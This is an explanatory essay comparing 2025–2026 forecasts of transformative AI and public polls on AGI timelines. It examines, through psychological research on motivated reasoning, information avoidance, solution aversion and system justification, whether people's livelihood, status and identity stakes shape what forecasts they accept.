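# How the public, policymakers and executives receive forecasts of transformative AI, and how their stakes in the status quo affect what they accept

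## What the forecasts say and what accepting one involves

Forecasts of transformative artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will be able to do most of the work people now do, and how much will change when they can. Researchers, AI companies and forecasting platforms publish them, and the earliest predicted dates are only a year or so away. Many people who hear these forecasts doubt them or carry on as before. A popular explanation is self-interest, since policymakers, executives and many others owe their income and standing to the way things are now, and so have a reason to hope the forecasts are wrong. Testing that explanation requires knowing what forecasters predict, what it means to accept a prediction, and what a person might lose by doing so.

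### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the coming years, predicted that the effect of superhuman AI would exceed that of the industrial revolution within a decade. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Because AGI is defined by its ability rather than its effect, it could exist for some time without transforming much, for instance if it cost too much to run or if the law kept it out of courts and hospitals. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many forecasters expect it to follow quickly once AI systems can do AI research, because each generation of systems could then help build a better one.

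A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, usually given as the probability that it arrives by a certain date. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance it will have arrived. This can differ from the most likely year. For example, a forecaster may think 2027 is the most likely year but have a later median because delays could last decades. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

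Timelines also differ in which event they predict. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes several events, including when a system with certain abilities exists, when it has some effect on the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Two people can agree on the date of one event and disagree by years about another.

### How far apart forecasters stood in 2026

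*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November forecast of the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. The online platform Metaculus pools the estimates of nearly 2,000 users on its AGI question, and *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the platform's figures for February. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the answers of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

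| Forecast | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | "Superhuman AI Researcher": a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | "Top-Expert-Dominating AI": better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
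| Metaculus, February 2026 | A single system that meets four conditions, among them a long Turing test and general robotic skill | 25% chance by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | A commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median year 2050 |

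The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving. Panel members estimated the chance that most of them will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then the year this will happen if it does. They put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. With an 80% chance of arrival, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, somewhere in the later 2050s. Superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their accuracy on earlier questions and not for knowledge of AI, gave a median only three years earlier than the experts did.

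Differences in definition explain less of the gap than one might expect. The AI Futures Project requires a system more able than top experts, while the institute requires one more able than a very good professional, yet the project's date is decades earlier. The institute's conditions on cost and commercial availability could explain some years of the difference, but hardly twenty. The Metaculus definition is harder to compare with these two. It includes a Turing test in which judges have two hours to unmask the system through text, images and audio. Manifold's betting market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the rules of that test. 80,000 Hours objects that the Metaculus definition is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind, and too lax because it leaves out the ability to carry through long projects, so a system might pass and still be unable to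 do most remote office jobs.

A difference in assumptions matters more. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible and governments did nothing to slow it. An official who expects governments to slow development could agree with every number in the project's model and still not expect such systems in 2027.

The dates of the forecasts matter too, because opinion changed quickly during the year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Then METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress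 at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one. Their most aggressive model had given that figure a chance of less than 4%. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The institute's panel had answered in the spring, months before METR's estimate was available.

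The median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was some 50 years away in 2020. It then came much closer, but in the year to February 2026 it moved two years later, to 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. Undated copies of Metaculus' own pages give different dates, with July 2032 on the page for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and November 2030 in the question list.

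Close followers of the field also disagree about the November forecasts. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, but calls it a clear mistake to dismiss the possibility. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's and Google's own data on AI at work show far shorter tasks and slower growth than the fast forecasts imply. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most people had expected too little progress. Many informed people doubt a date of 2027, or even of 2035, so a person's doubt is not by itself evidence of a motive.

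### Belief, personal relevance and action

Ruth is a hypothetical senior civil servant in a ministry of employment. She has read the forecasts and thinks there is perhaps a 70% chance of AGI by 2035. She expects her own post to survive because ministers will want a human to answer for the advice they get. She doesn't talk about any of this at work.

Accepting a forecast involves believing it, thinking it applies to oneself, and acting on it. Ruth thinks the forecast is probably true, but she does not think it applies to her, and she neither acts on it nor talks about it. A pollster who asked her when AGI will arrive would count her as a believer, while one who asked whether AI threatens her job would count her as unworried. Colleagues who know her only from meetings probably take her for a sceptic. Each would be right about one part of acceptance but wrong to infer the others from it.

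Ruth's stake could be influencing any of these parts, or none. Her confidence about her post may be justified, since a forecast about what AI can do doesn't settle what ministers will let it do. But the same argument applies to many other jobs in which somebody has to answer for the result, and if Ruth applies it only to her own, she is making an exception for herself. She may be keeping silent because she fears looking eccentric, or because she knows of no decision in her office that the forecast would change. In either case, her stake hasn't changed her belief, which remains at 70%.

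People can also act on a forecast they think is unlikely to come true. 80,000 Hours gives the analogy of an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. No sensible person would treat the lack of consensus as a reason to board. A colleague of Ruth's who gives AGI by 2035 a 15% chance might commission a contingency plan for the same reason, and would then have done more about the forecast than Ruth has.

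People's public statements are an unreliable guide to what they believe, and can overstate or understate it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, shortened his estimate for AGI to two or three years in the autumn of 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. His estimate may still be sincere, but listeners have to allow for his purpose in stating it, just as Ruth's colleagues would have to allow for the reasons behind her silence.

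### Livelihood, status and identity

A stake in the status quo is what a person would lose if the present order changed. The losses fall into three kinds.

A livelihood stake is a person's income and means of earning it, such as a salary, a pension that depends on further years of service, or a qualification that took a decade to get. Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports an extreme forecast of livelihood loss from Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic speaking for himself. He expects nearly everyone to have to change occupation first. After that, he said, people could become permanently unemployable and depend on the state for money, though this would take time because automating physical work would require billions of robots.

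A status stake is a person's standing with others, including their rank, their right to make decisions, and the deference they receive for their expertise. An identity stake is a person's sense of who they are, for example as a surgeon, a provider for a family, or a member of a trade whose workers take pride in their skill.

These stakes often go together, but not always. A retired surgeon on a secure pension has no livelihood to lose, but she may still find it painful to think that a machine could have done her life's work better. A clerk who dislikes his job but needs the wage has a large livelihood stake and little other stake. Ruth's contract may be secure enough that AGI would not affect her salary for years, even as ministers stopped asking for her opinion. A researcher who measured only her income would record almost no stake.

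### The hypothesis

The claim at issue is that people resist a forecast in proportion to what they would lose by accepting it. The best-known earlier version comes from the American novelist Upton Sinclair, who ran for governor of California in 1934 and lost. In a book about the campaign, he recalled telling audiences that it is hard to get a man to understand something if his salary depends on his not understanding it. Al Gore quoted the line in his 2006 film on climate change, *An Inconvenient Truth*.

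People who worry about AI apply the remark to employees of AI companies, whose pay and prospects give them little reason to dwell on the dangers, and to professionals and officials outside the industry, whose positions depend on human expertise staying scarce. Sceptics apply it to the forecasters, because a stake can also make a forecast easier to believe. 80,000 Hours, which takes short timelines seriously, lists an incentive to hype among the weaknesses of forecasts by company leaders, who have funds to raise.

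Sinclair's remark fits some of these people better than others. The man he describes would lose his salary *by understanding*. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who came to think the work too dangerous might feel bound to resign, so the belief itself could end her income. A translator would lose her income if AI took over translation, whatever she had believed beforehand. Disbelief spares her only some years of worry and perhaps the trouble of retraining. She may want the forecast to be false as much as the engineer does, but we would need evidence from psychology, beyond Sinclair's remark, to show that such a wish can influence her belief when disbelief protects her from so little.

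### What would count as evidence

To show that stakes affect what people believe, we have to compare people who have different stakes but the same information. Otherwise we can't separate the effect of stakes from the effect of knowledge, because the two tend to go together. If radiologists doubt more than the public does that AI will replace radiologists, they may be protecting themselves, or they may know how much of the job isn't reading scans.

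An experiment could separate the effect of information from the effect of a livelihood stake. Researchers would give a group of radiologists the same forecast and the same evidence for it, and tell a random half that the government had guaranteed their incomes for life. The guarantee would not affect how fast the technology improves. If the radiologists told about it thought an early date more likely, the livelihood stake could explain the difference, since both halves had the same information about the technology. If both halves gave the same date but those without the guarantee were less willing to discuss it with colleagues, the stake would have affected what they were willing to say but not what they believed.

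Surveys that only compare people with large and small stakes also face the problem that beliefs can affect what people have at stake. A student who thinks AGI is fifty years away has more reason to begin twelve years of medical training than one who expects it in five. A decade later, the doctors will have more to lose and will also be more sceptical, even if self-interest never distorted anyone's judgement.

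It must also be possible for evidence to count against the explanation. Some who use it attribute all doubt to self-interest and call every believer who has something to lose courageous, so no observation could prove them wrong. Tao Lin draws his salary from an AI company and says that such companies should cut their research to about a quarter of its present pace. One man does not refute a claim about tendencies, but a large sample of people like him should count against it. So should a finding that people with much to lose are no more doubtful than equally informed people with little to lose. They might even be less doubtful, since someone whose living is under threat has a strong reason to examine the threat closely.

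## How a personal stake can change a belief

People can't disbelieve a forecast just by wanting it to be false, so a stake can change their beliefs only through what they choose to read, how hard they check it and how much weight they give it. Psychologists have studied these habits for decades, mostly by giving people worrying news about their health or data on American political disputes. Economists have used similar ideas to work out when the resulting bias should be large or small. Very little of this research concerned AI, so applying it to AI forecasts takes some extrapolation.

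### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, while still needing that conclusion to look justified. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the existing experiments and argued that people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and don't notice that a different wish would have led them to different facts. If they can't build a good enough case, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

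In an experiment published in 1987, Kunda asked men and women to read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably started with the same beliefs. The women differed only when the article described the health risks as serious. Kunda didn't assign people to consume more or less caffeine, so the heavy and light consumers may have differed in other ways. But to explain the results, any such difference would have to matter only among women and only when the risks were described as serious, so a personal stake is the more natural explanation.

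A later experiment by Sherman and Kunda examined how people doubt findings that threaten them. Participants read a detailed description of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. In one version caffeine made the disease worse, which threatened heavy consumers, and in the other it held the disease back, which threatened people who consumed little. Threatened readers listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated those methods as less sound, but they still rated the strong parts of the study above the weak parts. By analogy, an executive with much to lose would think a careful AI forecast somewhat less careful than a reader with nothing to lose would, but wouldn't dismiss it as worthless.

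Motivation can also affect when people stop checking. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment, published in 1992, in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Ditto and Lopez told some people that green meant they had the deficiency and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who were hoping for green waited longer before they accepted the result. Someone who stops after one reassuring article about AI, but looks for a second opinion after an alarming one, is doing much the same.

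Kunda discusses a weakness in most of these early experiments, which is that people who want different things often believe different things to begin with. In 1965 Kassarjian and Cohen found that the US Surgeon General's report on smoking persuaded smokers less than non-smokers. Smokers may have been protecting themselves, or they may have already thought smoking fairly safe, which would be one reason they smoked. Kunda concluded that prior beliefs could not explain everything, because the few researchers who had tried to rule them out by 1990 got similar results. Her own caffeine study was a large part of that evidence.

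Her review also covers experiments in which people had a reason to be accurate, either because they expected to justify their judgements to others or because they knew the judgement would affect another person's life. These participants relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In two studies by Philip Tetlock, telling people that they would have to justify themselves helped only if they were told before they saw the information. Wanting to be right didn't remove every bias, and people who expected to defend their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details than others did.

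### What a discount does to a probability

A small bias in weighing evidence can produce a large difference in belief. Suppose that two of Ruth's colleagues at the ministry, Anna and Tom, both think there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2035. A research group then publishes a study of AI systems completing long projects unaided. Such a study is four times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio, and people can update a belief by multiplying its odds by this ratio.

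A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Anna gives the study its full weight and multiplies her odds by 4, which brings them to 4 to 9, or about 31%. Tom's career depends on expertise that AGI would make cheap. He notices that the study covered only a few kinds of project and multiplies his odds by only 2, which brings them to 2 to 9, or about 18%. He can honestly say that he took the study seriously, since it led him to nearly double his estimate.

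If two more independent studies of equal strength appear, Anna's belief rises to 88%. Tom discounts each one as he did the first and reaches 47%. They began with the same belief and read the same three studies, and Tom didn't reject any of them. As Kunda's account would lead us to expect, he also made no criticism that a neutral colleague would have found absurd.

### Information avoidance

Tom could have avoided the trouble by not reading the studies. Information avoidance is choosing not to learn something free and useful because it would be unpleasant to know. Traditional economics has difficulty explaining this, because it assumes that people value information only for helping them make better decisions and can ignore it when it doesn't help. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) review the theory and experiments and argue that people can also care about what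 they know apart from its use in decisions. For example, a person may prefer not to know about an illness even when knowing would help her treat it.

Rea's article for Carnegie Mellon University, *Information Avoidance*, gives everyday examples from the review: dieters who don't look at the calories in a dessert, and people at high risk of a disease who avoid screening. To count such behaviour as avoidance, Golman and colleagues need to rule out ordinary reasons for not finding out. Someone who skips an expensive medical test may be saving money, but she may also be using the price as an excuse, to herself as much as to others. An observer can be fairly sure that she doesn't want the result only if the test is free and has no side effects, such as a higher insurance premium.

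The evidence that people avoid information comes from many settings and methods, so it doesn't depend on whether one famous experiment replicates. It is harder to show that a particular person is avoiding information, because AI forecasts are long and technical, and a busy official has many innocent reasons not to read one. To test for avoidance, a researcher would have to offer officials a free one-page summary and see whether those with more at stake declined it more often. Surveys of belief would probably miss avoidance. If Tom reads nothing, he will keep telling pollsters 10%, and they won't be able to distinguish him from someone who read everything and found it unconvincing.

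### Identity-protective cognition

People engage in identity-protective cognition when they accept or reject a claim according to whether it fits their group or role. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale who developed the idea, argues that this can serve a person's interests. An ordinary voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but he may lose his friends' respect if he disagrees with them.

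In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested the idea by giving about 1,100 American adults an arithmetic problem. In the problem, 223 of the 298 people who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse. Of the 128 people who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The data count against the cream, because 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the large number 223 makes it look effective. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and where crime had fallen or risen. Kahan and colleagues also swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so that the right answer favoured the cream or the ban in some versions and counted against it in others.

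In total, 59% of participants got the problem wrong. Numeracy, or skill with numbers, helped a great deal with the skin cream version, which about 75% of the top tenth on a numeracy test answered correctly. Only 57% of the top tenth answered the gun ban version correctly. High numeracy helped liberals mainly when the data showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives mainly when the data showed that it increased crime, so the most numerate participants were the most divided. Kahan and colleagues took this to mean that people use their skill to look past the obvious answer only when they dislike it.

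The finding became popular because it implied that intelligence makes partisans worse. It has not replicated well. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people favoured answers that suited them, but did not find the numeracy effect. Kahan objected to their calling this a failure to replicate, pointing out that their study had a different number of participants and a different spread of numeracy and ideology. One of them conceded the point. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces the correspondence.

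That objection applies less to later work. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) had enough participants to detect the effect and still did not reproduce it. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) used a large, nationally representative sample of Americans and five contentious issues. It found that more numerate people read the tables more accurately whether or not they liked the answer. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues gave a modified version of the task, about immigration policy, to 746 Western Europeans, fewer than they had planned. They found that people reasoned less well about data that went against their outlook, but the highly numerate were no more polarised than the rest.

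The simpler claim, that people read data in favour of their own side, has stronger support. Stagnaro and colleagues found this bias even after allowing for what participants already believed about each issue. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports an exception. When 1,114 people were tested on data about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every question. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 adults on the gun and skin-cream problems. They found a numeracy effect when they sorted participants by their earlier attitude to the issue, but not when they sorted them by political identity. That result suggests that people were defending an opinion more than a group. Liberals and conservatives also seem about equally prone to the bias.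 Guay and Johnston found this in a 2022 study, and Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues confirmed the finding when they rechecked it.

These replications leave little reason to suspect, as some people who warn about AI do, that clever sceptics are especially good at talking themselves out of believing a forecast. A professional body might still encourage its members to doubt that AI can do their work, but the experiments concern political parties, and a profession may not influence its members as strongly.

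A person may also give a partisan answer without believing it. In *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, Khanna and Sood (2018) gave people similar tables and offered a random group a small payment for reporting accurately what the data showed. The payment reduced the bias, so some participants must have understood the data and given the answer they preferred anyway. But it also made people more biased when judging how credible the data were. An executive who plays down AI in a survey could likewise be expressing a loyalty while privately holding a quite different estimate.

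### Solution aversion

People sometimes object to a forecast only after they hear what somebody wants to do about it. This is an example of solution aversion, which is doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed it as one reason American Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do.

In the main experiment reported in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the century, together with a proposed policy. Among Republicans, 22% said they believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology. The policy made no difference to Democrats.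 Another experiment found the bias on the other side, among people who favoured gun control. They were more likely to play down how common violent home break-ins were if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The climate result is striking because the policy contained no information about the temperature. But each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants, whom Campbell and Kay divided by party and by policy. If each group had 40 Republicans, the margin of error on the 33-point difference would be about 20 points either way, so the effect could be much smaller than reported. Campbell and Kay called for larger samples, and there appears to be no published direct replication. When other researchers repeat social-science studies from that period, they confirm the finding about half the time, usually with a much smaller effect.

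Surveys of the wider public can't show whether a personal stake changes belief. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that people who believed in climate change were more likely to support a climate policy, and that the relationship was at least as strong among Republicans as among Democrats. They acknowledge that dislike of the policies may have reduced belief in climate change, but belief may equally have increased support for the policies.

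If solution aversion is real, it could easily apply to AI, since people often hear a short timeline from someone who also wants to slow research or regulate companies. An executive who would otherwise accept the forecast might start looking for flaws in it when someone uses it to argue for a licence requirement. He might do this even if he expected to benefit from AGI, because the threat to him comes from the proposed remedy.

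### System justification

The psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994 that people are motivated to see the existing social order as fair and legitimate, even when it treats them badly, a tendency they called system justification. It would give people a reason to resist forecasts of upheaval, and that reason would have little to do with their own salaries. A clerk who dislikes his job and would lose little if the social order changed might still not want to believe that it is about to change.

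According to research reported in PsyPost's *Psychological link found between climate change denial and belief in free market* (2016), Americans may be more willing to accept the evidence for climate change if they believe the economy is strong and stable. One interpretation is that people who think the system is secure have less need to defend it against bad news. People may also feel better able to afford a remedy when the economy is doing well, which would be closer to solution aversion.

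The strongest version of system justification theory, which Jost and colleagues put forward in 2003, holds that disadvantaged people sometimes defend the system more than advantaged people do, because they have to reconcile themselves to it. Mark Brandt tested this in 2013 with American and international surveys covering more than 150,000 people. On average, disadvantaged people supported the system about as much as advantaged people did, or less. This counts against the prediction that most clearly separated system justification from self-interest, since self-interest can explain why people who do well out of a society approve of it. It doesn't refute the general idea that people like to think well of the society they live in.

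### When should the bias be large?

The psychological experiments show that wishes can affect beliefs, but they give little indication of how much bias to expect from a particular person. Economists have tried to work this out by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of holding a belief. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005) starts from the observation that people enjoy looking forward to good things and suffer from dreading bad ones. Optimism therefore makes life more pleasant now but leads to worse decisions later. In the paper's model, people hold the beliefs that give them the best balance of the two over their lives. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's *Mindful Economics* (2016) takes a similar view and describes how people protect a comforting belief, for instance by avoiding unwelcome information or explaining it away.

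A simplified version, which is only an illustration and not either pair's actual model, makes the reasoning easier to follow. A person faces a possible loss *L*, such as the end of her career, and an unbiased reading of the evidence gives it probability *p*. She settles on a belief *b* that makes the following as large as possible:

−*aLb* − (*c*/2)(*b* − *p*)²

The first term is dread, which grows with the size of the loss, with how likely she believes it to be, and with *a*, the weight she gives to such feelings. The second is the cost of acting on a mistaken belief. It grows with the square of the error, and *c* measures how much errors cost her. The best balance comes where a little less dread is worth exactly as much as the extra error it requires, and this gives:

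*b* = *p* − *aL*/*c*

Suppose *p* is 0.4 and *aL* is 0.1. If *c* is 0.5, she believes the probability is 0.2, half of what the evidence supports. If *c* is 2, she believes it is 0.35. Her belief can't go below zero, so someone with a large enough stake and little enough to lose from being wrong would dismiss the forecast entirely.

A little bias is tempting because the error is squared. With *c* at 0.5, lowering *b* from 0.40 to 0.39 reduces dread forty times as much as it increases the penalty for error. That ratio falls with each further step. This could explain why a translator might doubt a forecast even though her doubt wouldn't protect her income. Doubt would modestly relieve her worry, and if she has no savings to move and no other trade to learn, being wrong would do her little further harm, so her *c* is close to zero.

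The bias grows with the stake and shrinks when errors do the believer more harm. Someone with more to lose can therefore be less biased, a prediction that the popular version of the self-interest argument misses. The translator has *aL* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.5. An executive may have twice as much to lose, but mistakes harm him four times as much because he must decide this year whether to build a new office or sign a ten-year contract. His belief is 0.3, while the translator's is 0.2.

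However, *c* may be low for the person who decides and high for everyone else, for example if an executive will retire before the contract turns out badly, or a minister will have moved to another department. Bénabou and Tirole explain that denial can also spread within an organisation. If a firm's leaders refuse to prepare, its employees' prospects get worse, which makes the truth more painful to face and gives employees more reason to deny it too.

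The formula also applies to gains. For someone who would profit from AGI, *L* is negative, so *b* is higher than *p*. An investor in AI companies would then expect AGI sooner than the evidence warrants, as sceptics say the forecasters do.

Kunda's review offers some support for both halves of the prediction. Heavy caffeine consumers doubted the article only when the risk was serious, and people who expected to answer for their judgements were less prone to several biases. But a 2013 study of Huntington's disease by Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey suggests that we shouldn't rely too much on the consequences of error to correct beliefs. It found that people at risk of this fatal inherited illness rarely take the genetic test, though it is accurate and costs them little. Those who don't take it are optimistic about their health and make decisions about matters such as retirement as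 if they didn't have the disease. These mistakes can be very expensive, so in terms of the formula, their dread must be large enough to outweigh that expense.

Nobody has measured *a* or *c* for executives or officials thinking about AI, so we can't use the formula to work out whose bias is larger in practice. It also leaves out people whose fear makes them overestimate a danger. Worry can make a person search for news about a threat as well as avoid it, but the formula covers only people who relieve their worry by disbelieving the threat.

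### Distrust without a motive

A person who discounts evidence may be reasoning soundly. Tom halved the weight of the study, and his career gives him a motive for doing so. But suppose the study came from an AI company that was raising money. A company certain to report honestly would have an 80% chance of publishing such a result if AGI was coming by 2035 and a 20% chance if it wasn't, which gives the ratio of 4 that Anna used. Tom thinks there is a 2 in 7 chance that this company would have published an impressive result whatever the truth. Allowing for this raises the chances to about 86% and 43%, and the ratio falls to 2. Tom then arrives at 18% by following the rules of probability, without being influenced by what he wants to be true.

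This is the Bayesian objection to much of the research on motivated reasoning, named after the rule that Anna and Tom both used to update their odds. Rational people can react differently to the same evidence if they trust its source to different degrees or began with different beliefs. Kunda gives the example of an experiment in which Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Holt told people that they had done well or badly on a test of social sensitivity. Those told they had done badly then thought less of a study that supported the test and more of a study that criticised it. A person with good reason to think herself sensitive *should* doubt a test on which she does badly, so this reaction could be rational even though it looks defensive.

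If the same company reported that its progress had stalled, Tom would be right to trust that report more, because a company with funds to raise has little reason to invent bad news about its own progress. Accepting it more readily than a report of good news would not by itself show that he was applying a double standard.

A better test would ask Tom to rate the study's methods before he learned its result. If he lowered his rating after seeing the result, distrust of the company couldn't be the reason, because he knew from the start who had done the study. His prior belief could still explain the change, since a result that seems very unlikely is some evidence that the method went wrong. The same explanation could apply to Lord, Ross and Lepper's 1979 experiment. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found more fault with the methods of whichever study contradicted them, but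 each group also had a prior opinion about what a sound study would show.

As with the radiologists, separating the two explanations requires a comparison with people whose careers are safe. Here, those people must also share Tom's starting belief and his distrust of the company. The men in Kunda's caffeine experiment were close to such a comparison group, so her result is better evidence that a stake can change a belief than the finding that smokers doubted the Surgeon General.

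## What the public expects, and how it responds to an earlier date

Surveys give conflicting results on whether the public disbelieves in AGI, and self-interest can explain that disbelief only if it exists. In the autumn of 2025, about half of the American adults in one poll said that AI as capable as human experts would exist within two years. A year earlier, fewer than three in ten Swedes had said that AI would ever be able to do every job as well as a person. The two countries may differ, but the polls also asked different questions, and people's answers about AGI depend heavily on how pollsters ask.

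### Surveys that asked about AGI

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports the Swedish survey. Of a random sample of 4,046 adults invited between June and October 2024, 1,026 took part. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six possible developments. Only 28.4% expected computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and they tended to put this more than 20 years away. Major medical breakthroughs were expected by 82.6%, typically within six to ten years.

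The research firm Bryson Gillette conducted the American poll, questioning 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% expected "expert-level AI" within two years, and the same share expected "superhuman AI" within five. The institute released the results alongside a public statement it had organised, described in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, so it had an interest in the findings, though anyone can check the questionnaire for bias.

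Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gave respondents a description of expert-level AI before they answered. It listed abilities such as diagnosing patients as well as specialist doctors do, and added that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all working on it. Someone who had never thought about the matter could reasonably take this as a hint that such AI was close. The Swedish question gave no such hint and set a higher bar by asking about "all types of jobs". A Swede who expected AI to do a lawyer's job by next year, but not a plumber's, should have answered no.

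The response options biased the answers in the same direction. Swedes who were unsure had to choose between "will" and "will not", while Americans could choose among "already exists", five ranges of years, "never" and "not sure", and very few chose "never". People who think AGI is possible but far off can pick a late date if the pollster offers one, but a yes-or-no question may lead them to say no.

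Some answers suggest that respondents were expressing a general mood about AI. More Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could do every job. These answers can be consistent, because a machine might outwit people but be unable to do some physical jobs. But Fors Connolly and colleagues also found a group, 42% of the sample, in which about two-thirds or more expected each of three bad outcomes: mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable AI. Many of these people may have had one broad worry about AI and applied it to each question.

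### A median of two years

The shortest public timeline comes from the Sentience Institute, which runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports 2023 medians of two years to AGI and five years each to human-level AI and superintelligence. The AGI figure comes from a supplementary survey in May–July 2023, described in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023). If it reflected a considered forecast, the typical American would have expected AGI by mid-2025, well before most professional forecasters did.

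The median covers only respondents who named a number of years, so it leaves out those who thought AGI already existed or never would. Suppose that 10 people in 100 say "already", 60 say "never" and 30 name a number, with half of those 30 naming two years or less. The median is then two years, although only 25 of the 100 expect AGI by then and most think it will never come. The real answers may have been much less lopsided, but we can't tell from the median alone.

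Respondents also seem to have understood the terms differently from forecasters, who usually treat AGI and human-level AI as roughly the same. A three-year gap between the two dates makes little sense unless "artificial general intelligence" suggested something less impressive to respondents, perhaps a chatbot that can talk about anything.

The latest published AIMS wave, from November and December 2024, shows that results also depend on the choice of sample. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the same questions to 1,099 adults from panels matched to the census and to 1,510 from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. For example, 17% of the census-matched group and 11% of the Prolific group believed that sentient AI already existed. The report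 repeats the finding that Americans expect general intelligence and superintelligence within two to five years, but gives no new median for AGI. The institute ran another wave in 2025, which Pauketat (2026) mentions in *2025 End of Year Summary* without giving results.

AI researchers also give substantially different dates when a survey frames the question differently, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. We therefore shouldn't read the public's inconsistency as a sign of ignorance, and even less as one of denial.

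### General belief and particular doubts

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked both the public and experts about AGI, but a simpler YouGov question from the same season is easier to interpret. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people. Ten per cent said it already was, 44% thought it very or somewhat likely, 27% thought it unlikely and 19% weren't sure. So twice as many people accepted the idea as rejected it, though the question didn't specify a date.

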